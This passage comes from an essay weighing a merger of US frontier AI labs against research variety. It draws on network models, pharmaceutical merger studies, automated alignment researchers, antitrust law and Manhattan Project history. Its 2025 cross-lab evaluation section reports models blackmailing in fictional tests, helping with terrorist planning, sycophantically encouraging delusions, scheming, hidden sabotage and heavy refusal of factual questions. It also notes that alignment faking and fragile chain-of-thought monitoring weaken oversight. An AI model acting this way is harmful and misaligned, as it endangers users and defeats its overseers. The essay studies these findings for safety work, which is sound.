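With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the cycle was less than two percentage points more reliable than the complete network when the better method succeeded 51% of the time. At 52.5% and above, the two were equally reliable. The number of researchers also mattered. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of simulations and the cycle found it in all of them, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds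 and the cycle took 1,977.

Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that sparse communication helps only when a problem is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each round produces little data. Otherwise it only slows the group down. They never found a case in this model where a network connecting everyone to everyone else was more reliable, so their result narrows the conditions under which Zollman's holds without reversing it.

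Rosenstock and colleagues also examined a model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option that looks worse. With eight researchers, the cycle earned more on average when they did this 5% of the time, but the complete network earned more when they did it 35% of the time. A group can therefore share everything and still avoid settling too early, provided its members keep experimenting. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest recruiting more stubborn or exploratory researchers, or setting a standard for how much evidence a group needs before it drops a theory. Both seem better to them than hiding data from people who have too little of it.

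It is unclear which case alignment resembles. There are only a few frontier labs, large training runs are rare and expensive, and two methods may look equally good until a system becomes much more capable. These features suggest a hard problem in a small group. But the labs employ many researchers who can run thousands of cheap experiments on small models, which suggests the opposite. Rosenstock and colleagues caution that models this simple match real research only loosely, so they are not a sound basis for numerical estimates about alignment.

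The models also treat trials as noisy but honest, so enough data will reveal the better method. But if an AI is only pretending to be aligned, more trials may make researchers more confident in a bad method, whether or not they share their results.

The more general claim that variety helps on hard problems has better support. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, reports that models and experiments have consistently found this benefit. In several of the experiments, people searched for the best of many options while seeing some of what others had tried. Limiting what they saw sometimes improved the group's performance by encouraging them to search more widely.

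The survey also includes a point in favor of a merger. In these models, exploration is a public good because the person who tries an unpromising option bears the risk while the whole group learns from the result. People acting alone may therefore explore too little. Companies have the same problem when they pay for risky alignment research that their rivals can use. A merged project would keep all the benefits of its own exploration, so it would have more reason than any single company to fund it. Whether it did would depend on its director and deadline.

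### What happened when companies merged

The best evidence on abandoned projects comes from drug companies, because researchers can follow individual drugs through development. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) studied more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies to see whether buyers shut down acquired projects that might compete with their own. They counted an acquired drug as overlapping if the buyer already had one for the same type of illness that worked in the same way.

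Acquired drugs were about 23% less likely to continue in development when the buyer already had a similar one. The effect was strongest where the buyer faced little competition or had many years left on its patent. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their data were intended to stop the other company's project.

These buyers were protecting profits from an existing drug. A national AI project would have less reason to protect sales, though its director might protect a favored method or the reputation of the people who invented it. Overlapping drugs are also similar to each other, so ending one removes less variety than ending an unusual project. The study shows that owners treat overlapping work differently after an acquisition, but its 23% figure does not apply to alignment research.

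*How Mergers Affect Innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared drug companies involved in 65 mergers reviewed by the European Commission with similar companies that had not merged. Patenting and research spending fell substantially at the merged companies and also fell at their rivals. But the study measured the total amount of research rather than its variety, and a national AI project would probably have more money than the labs it replaced.

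*The Road Not Taken* (2016), by the economist Igor Letina, presents a theoretical model in which companies choose among many approaches to the same innovation without knowing which will work. When there are more companies, they try more approaches in total but also duplicate each other's work more. In the model, a merger reduces both variety and duplication. Letina's companies compete for profits, so his result may not apply to a government project with other goals. But it suggests that the expected savings from ending duplication may come with a loss of variety.

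The closest precedent in AI is Google's April 2023 merger of two of its research units, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Before the merger, Brain researchers had helped build the PaLM family of language models, while DeepMind had built its own models, including Chinchilla. The merged unit concentrated on one family, Gemini. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, with a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers.

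A single lineage and fewer publications fit what critics of a national merger would predict. But Google combined the units a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and competition with OpenAI would have given it strong reasons to concentrate its efforts and keep more secrets even without a merger. DeepMind's alignment researchers also continued to work on several methods, and they publicly changed course on sparse autoencoders. No one seems to have systematically counted the two units' research lines before and after the merger, so the evidence about variety is anecdotal.

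### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can now propose alignment methods, run the experiments and decide what to try next. If they take over much of this work, the variety of research may depend less on the number of human teams than on the number of different models. Separate labs can each use their own models, while a merged project with one model lineage would rely on many copies of the same model, which might try similar approaches.

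Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve weak-to-strong training. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 if it performed as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 after a week. The nine copies, which shared findings and code on a common forum, reached 0.97 after another five days.

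Anthropic had given each copy of the model a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. Without these suggestions, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. So a few words of instruction restored some useful variety among identical models. However, prescribing their work step by step badly hurt the results.

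A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten kinds of misbehavior, one at a time, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and seeking power without a good reason. The agents read a survey of the literature, proposed training methods, and tested each one by training a small open model for about half an hour. They could see each other's results and scores, and a run could last up to 48 hours.

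Across all the runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods, but these were often variations on one idea. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant approach in the literature for each problem. On two of the ten problems, though, the agents moved to preference optimization when it started to score better.

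The lack of variety did not visibly hurt the agents' results. Scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely the agents searched and how well they did. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with AI safety experience and gave each idea to a new run. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't improve results either.

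People may not have been a good source of variety in this study. An AI judge gave the best human ideas novelty scores of 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power-seeking. The winning AI methods scored 39 and 42 before anyone asked the agents to be original. When Chen and colleagues had the agents discard ideas the judge rated too familiar, the winning methods' scores rose to 64 and 66. These more novel methods did at least as well on the agents' target benchmarks. In separate, open-ended tests of the trained models, the novel method was much better for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy.

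Rosenstock and colleagues would expect variety to matter least on problems like these, because each had benchmarks that quickly showed the agents when to abandon an approach. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that automated researchers have nothing to optimize until someone has discovered and measured a failure. A merged project would depend most on its researchers' judgment in those cases.

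The study also gives some idea of how sharing and secrecy might affect research. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' shared forum, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 23.3%, so more communication seems to have helped in this case. In another comparison, removing the literature survey reduced the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. If that effect is real, a lack of new publications would hurt automated researchers outside a secret project, much as it would hurt people. But each condition was run only once, so either difference could be luck.

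An older experiment found much more repetition when a model only had to suggest ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a Claude model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics in language processing. Only about 200 per topic were left after they removed near-duplicates. Yet expert reviewers rated the AI ideas they read as more novel, on average, than ideas from human experts. An idea can look original to a reviewer who sees it once, even if the model would suggest it repeatedly.

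Automation could also widen the search. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the nine-copy experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers. At that price, a merged project could afford to try methods that no lab would now assign a person to, if someone told the agents to look beyond the standard literature.

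It is uncertain how much variety instructions can produce. Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make AI researchers differ: add randomness to their outputs, prompt them to take different perspectives, or build them from different data and network designs. A merged project could do the first two with a single model. But they argue that the same training produces both a model's mistakes and its critiques of its own work, so if the model lacks information about some chemical interaction, its critiques generally will too. They expect AI researchers with different designs to share far fewer errors.

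Today's rival models would provide only part of that benefit, since they share a basic design and often make the same mistakes. All the agents in Anthropic's experiment and in the study by Chen and colleagues were versions of Claude, so neither shows whether a mixed team would have tried a wider range of methods. A merged project could cheaply run another thousand copies of its best model, but it would need another large training run to develop a second model family.

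## What would pooled staff, computing power and findings gain?

Keeping the labs separate also has disadvantages. Researchers at one lab may spend months on an idea that a rival has already tried and dropped without saying so. They can use only the computing power their own company gives them, and if they find a method that works, they can apply it only to their own company's models. Merging the safety teams could ease all these problems and might also let researchers try methods that no company will pay for.

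Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published comparable figures for 2025 or 2026 on how many people work on alignment or how much computing power they get. Outsiders therefore cannot say how large the merged team would be, and they cannot measure the gains from pooling, only describe them. The best-known figure dates from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new alignment team, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

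### The case for one team

A merged team could avoid duplicating work. After Anthropic ran a set of safety tests on OpenAI's models, OpenAI (2025) noted that many of the tests closely matched its own research agenda, so the two labs had probably been building similar tests. If three teams of equal size each spent 30% of their time on work that the other two were also doing, a merged team could do that work once and free a fifth of its staff for something new. Some repetition is worth keeping, as the dispute over sparse autoencoders showed. But separate labs can't choose which work to repeat, because they often don't know what the others are doing.

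The larger gain may come from sharing work that the labs never publish. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, write that companies do a significant fraction of the work on alignment testing and publish it late or not at all. They think this limits the exchange of ideas and creates blind spots.

Secrecy about training causes similar problems. Dung and Mai considered emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes broad misbehavior. The original experiments mainly used OpenAI's models, and the public doesn't know whether OpenAI trained those models with AI feedback. So Dung and Mai couldn't tell from the experiments whether constitutional training might prevent the problem, and had to reason that it probably wouldn't. In a merged project, they could have asked a colleague how the models were trained.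 They could also have asked about failures, which companies have little reason to publicize. A team that knows a rival's promising method failed in a large model can avoid the method or look for the cause.

Pooled computing power would help most with experiments too big for any one team. Suppose a convincing test of a new way to pretrain models needs 10 units of computing power, and each of three labs gives its alignment team 4 units a year. A single team would take two and a half years to accumulate enough, and by then the test might be out of date. The merged team would have 12 units a year and could run the test in the first year. Small experiments would gain much less, since each lab can already run them.

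Researchers in a merged project would also have only one management to persuade. Today, if someone at Anthropic finds a better alignment method, executives at OpenAI and Google have to learn about it, be convinced that it works and accept its drawbacks before it protects their users. But a single owner does not guarantee that every model gets the best alignment method. OpenAI offered its reasoning model o3 and GPT-4o at the same time, yet in Anthropic's tests o3 cooperated much less with harmful requests than GPT-4o did.

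The last gain is time. If American companies stopped racing each other, the merged project could delay a training run to investigate a warning sign without losing customers to a domestic rival. Forethought adds that pooled computing power could reduce racing later by speeding up American development early on. A bigger lead over China would give the project more time to pause at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence. This is roughly what happens in the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*.

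### Who would pay for a safer method?

A merger could also increase the number of methods under development. Dung and Mai found that the alignment methods with the lowest safety tax (the added expense or lost performance from making a system safe) share nearly all their failure modes. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of these failure modes but have a high safety tax, so Dung and Mai expect private labs to reject them for fear of falling behind. They argue that publicly funded projects with a mission don't face the same pressure and, with enough resources, could be better placed to pursue such methods. If they are right, one national project could add methods that fail under different conditions, whereas three competing labs might all work on variations of the low-tax ones.

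Whether it would do so depends on the kind of tax. Iterated amplification and debate mainly require money and labor, because people have to split up the tasks or judge the arguments. A government willing to spend enough could hire thousands of people for this and would not need to recover the cost from customers. Scientist AI would instead lag behind conventional models. Dung and Mai think it is the more tractable of the two high-tax methods because it needs no human labeling and has no obvious limit on its performance. More money might shorten the delay without removing it, and a country in a race cares about delay as much as a company does.

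A simple calculation shows how much difference a merger could make. Suppose a project needs T months to reach some goal by conventional methods, and a safer method increases the time by a fraction s. The delay is s × T. If the project's lead over its closest rival is L months, it can use the safer method and stay ahead only if

s < L / T

The table uses invented leads and assumes that the goal is 24 months away.

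| Situation | Lead over closest rival | Largest affordable increase in time |
|---|---|---|
| Leading lab with an American rival close behind | 3 months | 12.5% |
| Merged American project with China behind it | 9 months | 37.5% |
| The same project after China merges its own labs | 4 months | 17% |

The merger makes methods that add between 12.5% and 37.5% to development time newly feasible. But a method that doubles the time is still infeasible in every row, and most of the gain disappears if China responds by merging its own labs. Forethought thinks China might do so, and its best guess is that China would speed up its development and try harder to steal model weights.

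A longer lead also helps only if the project's leaders are willing to use it to slow down. Forethought points out that if the government merges the labs in order to beat China, its public case for the merger could make it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a comfortable lead. The head of a national project who ordered a delay might have to explain to Congress why the country was letting a rival catch up, whereas a chief executive who delays a product has to answer to investors. Dung and Mai's argument works best for a public project that is not in a race, but every prominent proposal for a merger in the United States assumes a race.

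The same argument applies more strongly to researching a method than to using it. A project can study Scientist AI for years at a modest cost and take on the full tax only if it decides to build its flagship model that way. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve for this reason. For example, it isn't yet clear whether current training will produce models that resist being shut down. If it does, developers would benefit from having an alternative ready, such as training designed to make systems that don't resist. A company gains little from preparing a method it may never need, especially if competitors could use it too, but a government could treat that work as insurance.

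But a government could buy that insurance without merging the labs. Dung and Mai's case rests on public money, which could also go to universities, nonprofits or the existing labs. They think the labs are well placed to research debate because they already have the infrastructure. Money alone may not secure access to a frontier model for testing the results, however. A merged project would have an advantage there if its leaders were willing to share the model with the people working on the reserve methods.

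### The labs test each other's models

The case for pooling is weaker if the labs already share much of what matters. In their most ambitious exchange so far, in June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the external safety filters around its models so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They published their reports on the same day in August.

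Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its main tool was an auditing agent, a version of Claude that invented unusual situations, played the part of the user and held thousands of long conversations with the models. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, and researchers read some of them. Bowman and colleagues found no model from either company egregiously misaligned, but every model behaved worryingly in some situations:

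- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. Usually a direct request was enough.
- Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. Some models at first questioned a user's apparent delusions but began to encourage them after a few more messages.
- In fictional scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, o3 did it in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so the figures aren't comparable with those for the others.
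- Overall, o3 and o4-mini seemed to be aligned as well as Anthropic's own models or better, although o4-mini was more willing to help with misuse than o3 was.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were very good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Letting a model reason before it answered did not always help, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning.

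These results support the idea that outsiders notice different things. Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude, and OpenAI's testers had found many of their trick prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, so each set of tests reflected weaknesses that one lab knew about. OpenAI wrote that some of Anthropic's tests, such as those for whistleblowing and bizarre behavior, covered areas OpenAI did not prioritize. A single team writing all the tests might have left these out.

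The exercise also shows the limits of an agreement between rivals. The labs accessed each other's models through the same kind of public interface that customers use. Anthropic could not run tests that required reading OpenAI's private reasoning text. It also gave the models tools through a text format that it had developed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the format in about 6% of conversations. This made the tests of deception and self-preservation harder to interpret. In a test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well each model worked in Anthropic's setup. A merged team would have had the reasoning text, the weights and people who knew how to run both families of models.

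Anthropic was pleased with the exercise but expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its testing, because it takes a lot of organizing and expertise in unfamiliar models. Bowman and colleagues thought it would be easier for labs to release their test materials for anyone to use. Anthropic had begun doing this with its blackmail scenarios, sabotage tests and one of its auditing agents.

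### Warnings, tests and recipes

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also co-wrote the 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a fragile way to monitor AI agents. They urged developers to measure how well people could monitor their models' reasoning and to consider this when making training decisions. The paper gave the three labs' researchers a common position but did not bind their employers. OpenAI later built Astra with looped transformers, which could make such monitoring harder. A merger would have put the researchers under one employer, but that employer could have made the same choice.

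The labs also have a standing organization, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Such an agreement helps a company learn that a certain kind of attack works or that a model has acquired a dangerous skill, but it does less to help a researcher learn how another lab trained its model to be honest.

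Cooperation between the labs has grown since September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow development of the most capable systems. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He did not describe the work in detail.

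OpenAI has also given four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the responsible engineers. Apollo will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could secretly work against their developers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. This is far more access than Anthropic had in 2025, but none of the four is a rival lab.

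Six companies have signed the White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), but it may not lead them to share much with each other. The milestones that CNA reports from the December meeting all concern what each company does internally. For example, a committee of each company's board is to meet by January 31 to review compliance.

One complaint in late 2024 was that companies seldom share safety research that a competitor could build into a product. That now seems too harsh in one respect, because Anthropic has published its constitution, OpenAI has published its Model Spec, and both have described in outline how they train models on these documents. But since then the labs have mostly shared test results, test materials and warnings with each other. A merger would also pool the detailed methods that they have mostly kept private, including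 the data, the graders and the failed attempts.

### What rivals may agree on

The Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by every leading lab to develop its models more slowly could look like an agreement to restrict output. Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies seeking a broader exemption from Congress and regulators that would let them slow down together. Lehane, by contrast, saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety.

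Part of this disagreement may come from different meanings of "coordinate". In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that sharing information about incidents, model flaws and defensive techniques resembles that case, and that existing law can also accommodate joint testing. Discussions of release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are much riskier because they concern how the companies compete. An agreement among labs to slow down could therefore break antitrust law, though each lab may slow down on its own.

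Officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that request new regulations and an exemption at the same time, since the combination could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, and his department is reportedly considering new guidance. Most of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful. One doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court case in which engineers tried to defend a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid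 Antitrust Debate*, thinks the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Guidance describes how the agencies plan to enforce the law, but private parties and states can still sue. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the effort to attach it to the annual defense bill. If that effort fails, the exemption will probably need the support of the Democratic majorities elected in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans for AI as still unclear. Even if the exemption passes, it wouldn't cover a joint slowdown or an exchange of training methods unrelated to those threats.

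Large joint experiments have a more established legal route. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harms, and members that notify the government face limited damages. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this protection would be only partial for an agreement on pacing. The Act fits a shared experiment much better, because the members would be producing research together rather than restraining it.

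| Gain | Could separate labs get it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by people from other labs | Yes, as in 2025 | Organizing them and giving enough access |
| Warnings about attacks, flaws and incidents | Yes | Some remaining legal uncertainty |
| Experiments too large for one lab | Yes, through a joint venture or public funding | Agreeing on who pays and who owns the results |
| Training details and failed methods | In part | Trade secrets and antitrust risk |
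| Time saved by slowing down together | Probably only with government involvement | An agreement could count as restricting output |
| One alignment method on every frontier model | Only if all adopt it or the law requires it | Cost to each company, and disagreement about the method |

A merger would also face the legal problem. Forethought notes that US law already puts strong pressure on monopolies, and a merger of the leading labs would restrict competition far more than an agreement to share test results. The labs could hardly merge unless the government ordered it or gave them special permission. A government prepared to do that could also permit or require a joint slowdown, so a merger is not the only way to gain time.

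Without a merger, training details are harder to share than finished models. A company can let a rival test its model without revealing much about how the model was made, but it can't explain why an alignment method failed without describing the training. Outside evaluators might provide some of the benefit of a merger. If METR or Apollo had similar access at several labs, its staff could see that one lab had solved a problem that was still troubling another. Their confidentiality agreements might prevent them from explaining the solution, but they could at least tell the second lab that the problem was worth another try. The staff of a merged project could read the code themselves, provided the project let its teams see each other's work. The Manhattan Project, the model for many of these proposals, often kept its teams from doing so.

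## Have government projects kept rival methods alive?

The Manhattan Project kept many of its teams ignorant of each other's work, but it also paid for several rival methods at once. A single national project can therefore pursue several methods. Whether managers keep more than one depends largely on how much an extra method costs and how soon a test can show which to keep.

### When it pays to fund several routes

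In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, thought the Air Force chose its designs too early. Its planners tried to specify a whole weapon system before development began. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts the economists' reply that avoiding duplication was not always a virtue. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, by one of those economists, Richard Nelson (1959), models an alternative in which the Air Force starts several designs, builds a fairly cheap prototype of each and pays to finish only the best.

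Nelson's 1961 article on the subject uses a fighter aircraft as its example, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, sets out the numbers. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing it shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a 40% chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months. A poor one can also be made to work, but it needs $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds n prototypes at once, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6ⁿ, so

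Expected cost in millions of dollars = 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

Expected time in months = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ

The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month the program takes, the amount Nelson assumed the Air Force would pay to save a month.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
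| 3 at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |
| Up to 3, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million by cutting the chance of having to finish a poor design from 60% to 36%, so it is worth building even if time doesn't matter. The third costs more than it saves in development, but it is worth building because it shortens the program by about four months.

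Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option in the last row. The Air Force could build one prototype, try a second only if the first was poor, and stop at three. That is cheaper than any of the parallel plans, but slower. Building three at once costs about $10 million more and saves 19 months, so it is the better choice if a month is worth more than about $540,000. Scherer also found that funding more approaches is more worthwhile when each is less likely to succeed and when success is worth more. The case for trying approaches one at a time is stronger if early attempts teach researchers how to do better later.

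Nelson thought the case for parallel work was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. According to Lenfle, Nelson preferred more background research first if there was no hurry, and RAND's studies found that the benefit of adding another attempt fell quickly after three or four.

Alignment research seems to meet Nelson's conditions in its early stages. Experiments on small models are cheap compared with a frontier training run, much as prototypes are compared with a finished aircraft. A merged project in a race would therefore have a good economic reason to study several methods at once. Deciding when to stop the less successful ones is harder. In Nelson's example, the Air Force stops the losing designs as soon as the prototypes have flown, because finishing a design costs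 at least five times as much as building its prototype. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, a later study of the same problem, describes managers continuing several approaches "until a clear choice can be made".

### How the Manhattan Project made its bomb material

A fission bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which reactors produce from uranium. In 1942 nobody had made a useful quantity of either. That October, General Leslie Groves, who had just taken charge of the Manhattan Project, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of fissile material one bomb would need. He expected a margin of error of perhaps 25% or 50%. They told him their estimate was correct within a factor of ten, so a bomb they thought needed 100 pounds of plutonium might need anywhere from 10 to 1,000.

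According to Scherer, officials were considering five ways to produce bomb material in May 1942, each likely to cost about $100 million. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the program, warned that if they dropped some of the five they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". That November they dropped the centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms move outward. It had been among the favorites a year earlier, but the engineers couldn't get it to work well enough. Poorer countries that wanted enriched uranium later came to prefer it. So the managers were probably right to drop it during a war, even though it was a good method.

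The Manhattan Project built full-scale plants for two ways of enriching uranium. In gaseous diffusion, engineers pump uranium gas through very fine barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more easily. In electromagnetic separation, they send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply. By the spring of 1944, neither method was enriching uranium enough.

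Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, then suggested adding a third method, thermal diffusion, which separates atoms of different weights by heating one side of a liquid and cooling the other. Philip Abelson had been working on it independently for the Navy, and the project's leaders had rejected it early on as less promising. Oppenheimer proposed using it only to enrich uranium slightly before the other plants enriched it further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build the plant. By April 1945 the project had found the best arrangement, in which uranium went through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

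Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel research, including Nelson, missed this possibility. They assumed that managers would start with a fixed list of methods and pick a winner. In 1944 Groves and Oppenheimer instead added a method they had once rejected and combined three competitors into one process. They could do this because each plant took in uranium and put out slightly richer uranium, so its engineers didn't have to know how the others worked.

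Developers can combine most of the labs' alignment methods just as easily, by applying them to one model at different stages. A merged project could therefore keep several methods in one model, but they would mostly be methods that need few resources and that Dung and Mai expect to fail under the same conditions.

### The gun that could not work

Los Alamos worked on two designs for a fission bomb. In the gun design, ordinary explosives fire one piece of bomb material into another, and the combined mass is large enough for a chain reaction. In the implosion design, explosives surround a core of plutonium and squeeze it evenly. The gun was based on familiar artillery, so it had top priority. Most of the effort went into a plutonium gun, because the researchers expected that they could adapt it for uranium with only small changes. Oppenheimer assigned a small group to develop implosion as a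 backup. An even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, which he didn't expect to be ready during the war.

Scientists first measured plutonium using tiny samples made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, at Berkeley. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor, and the atoms in this sample split spontaneously five times as often. In a gun-type bomb, stray neutrons from these atoms would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. The scientists kept measuring until July and got the same result. Lenfle describes the project as at a dead end, because it had no bomb design that could use plutonium and too little uranium for the gun design.

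Within two weeks Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion. The new teams built on the small group's experiments and on suggestions that the mathematician John von Neumann had made the previous autumn. They still had to make a shock wave collapse the core with almost perfect symmetry, which nobody had done before, and they did not settle the design until about the end of February 1945. They tested the device at Trinity, in the New Mexico desert, on July 16. If Los Alamos had begun work on implosion only after the gun failed, the plutonium plants would probably have contributed nothing before the war ended.

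Oppenheimer also kept open the option of restarting the losing method. On July 18, 1944, he wrote to Groves that work specific to the plutonium gun should end immediately, but that the laboratory should be able to return to it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month. The laboratory was not to lose any essential people or equipment permanently in that period. He wanted these precautions because the measurements were new and the scientists might have misinterpreted them. A manager closing down an alignment method could set similar terms by keeping the method's researchers together and saving the models they had studied.

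Alignment research probably faces a similar risk of failure. A small model may not behave like a frontier model trained the same way, just as plutonium from the cyclotron did not behave like plutonium from the reactor. Los Alamos learned of the difference from a laboratory measurement, a year before anyone tried to explode a bomb.

The Manhattan Project was unusually well placed to fund rival methods. Lenfle stresses that it had President Roosevelt's full support and almost unlimited resources, and that Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few people who could see all the work and move staff between its parts. Groves believed that time mattered more than money, so if one method was good and another was promising, he wanted to build both. A national AI project might have as much money, but computing power would still be limited, and training a second kind of model would delay the first.

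### What secrecy cost

Groves allowed most people on the project to know only what their own jobs required. Los Alamos was a partial exception. Its scientists held a weekly colloquium to discuss the whole laboratory's work, because they thought everyone should understand how the parts fitted together. According to Lenfle, Groves accepted the colloquium, though he thought it did more for morale than for the exchange of information.

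The physicist Richard Feynman later described what happened at a site without such discussions. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were purifying uranium without knowing what it was for. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos, he saw them handling large containers of uranium solution and realized they planned to handle the enriched material the same way. The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and thought any smaller amount was safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount in solution can sustain a chain reaction. Such a reaction could have killed people with radiation, though it wouldn't have destroyed a city. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics to the plant's engineers, who then changed their designs.

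Secrecy may also have delayed the use of thermal diffusion. Abelson was developing it outside the Manhattan Project, and the project's leaders did not see how it could help their plants until the summer of 1944.

In Zollman's model, limited communication can protect a good method by preventing one unlucky result from discouraging everyone. The Manhattan Project instead kept its rival methods alive by giving them separate budgets and staff. Its secrecy mostly kept people from learning things they needed to know. A merged AI project with separate teams could likewise protect each team's funding while letting researchers read each other's results, although they might then pick up each other's mistakes.

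### A second weapons laboratory

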